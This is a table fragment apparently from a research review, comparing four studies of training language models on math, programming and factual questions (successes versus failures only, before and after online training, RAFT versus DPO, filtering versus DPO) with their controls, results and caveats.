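| Zhu and colleagues: successes only and failures only | 7,500 MATH problems | Problems and fresh samples drawn | Similar pass@1; failures only ahead by 5.7 points on MATH pass@256 | Number of solutions used; strong starting models |
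| Yue and colleagues: before and after online training | Mathematics, programming and visual tests | Test prompts, sampling settings and output limit | Trained models ahead with few attempts, original models with many | Effects of successes and failures not separated |
| Zhang and colleagues: RAFT and DPO | MATH and Numina-Math | Problems and sampling pipeline | DPO ahead by 2.6 points overall, level on the larger tests | Five answers on two small tests decide the lead |
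| Yang and colleagues: filtering and DPO | Factual questions | Starting models, questions and judge | Filtering ahead by 3.3 points | Fresh samples for filtering; fixed reference answers for DPO |
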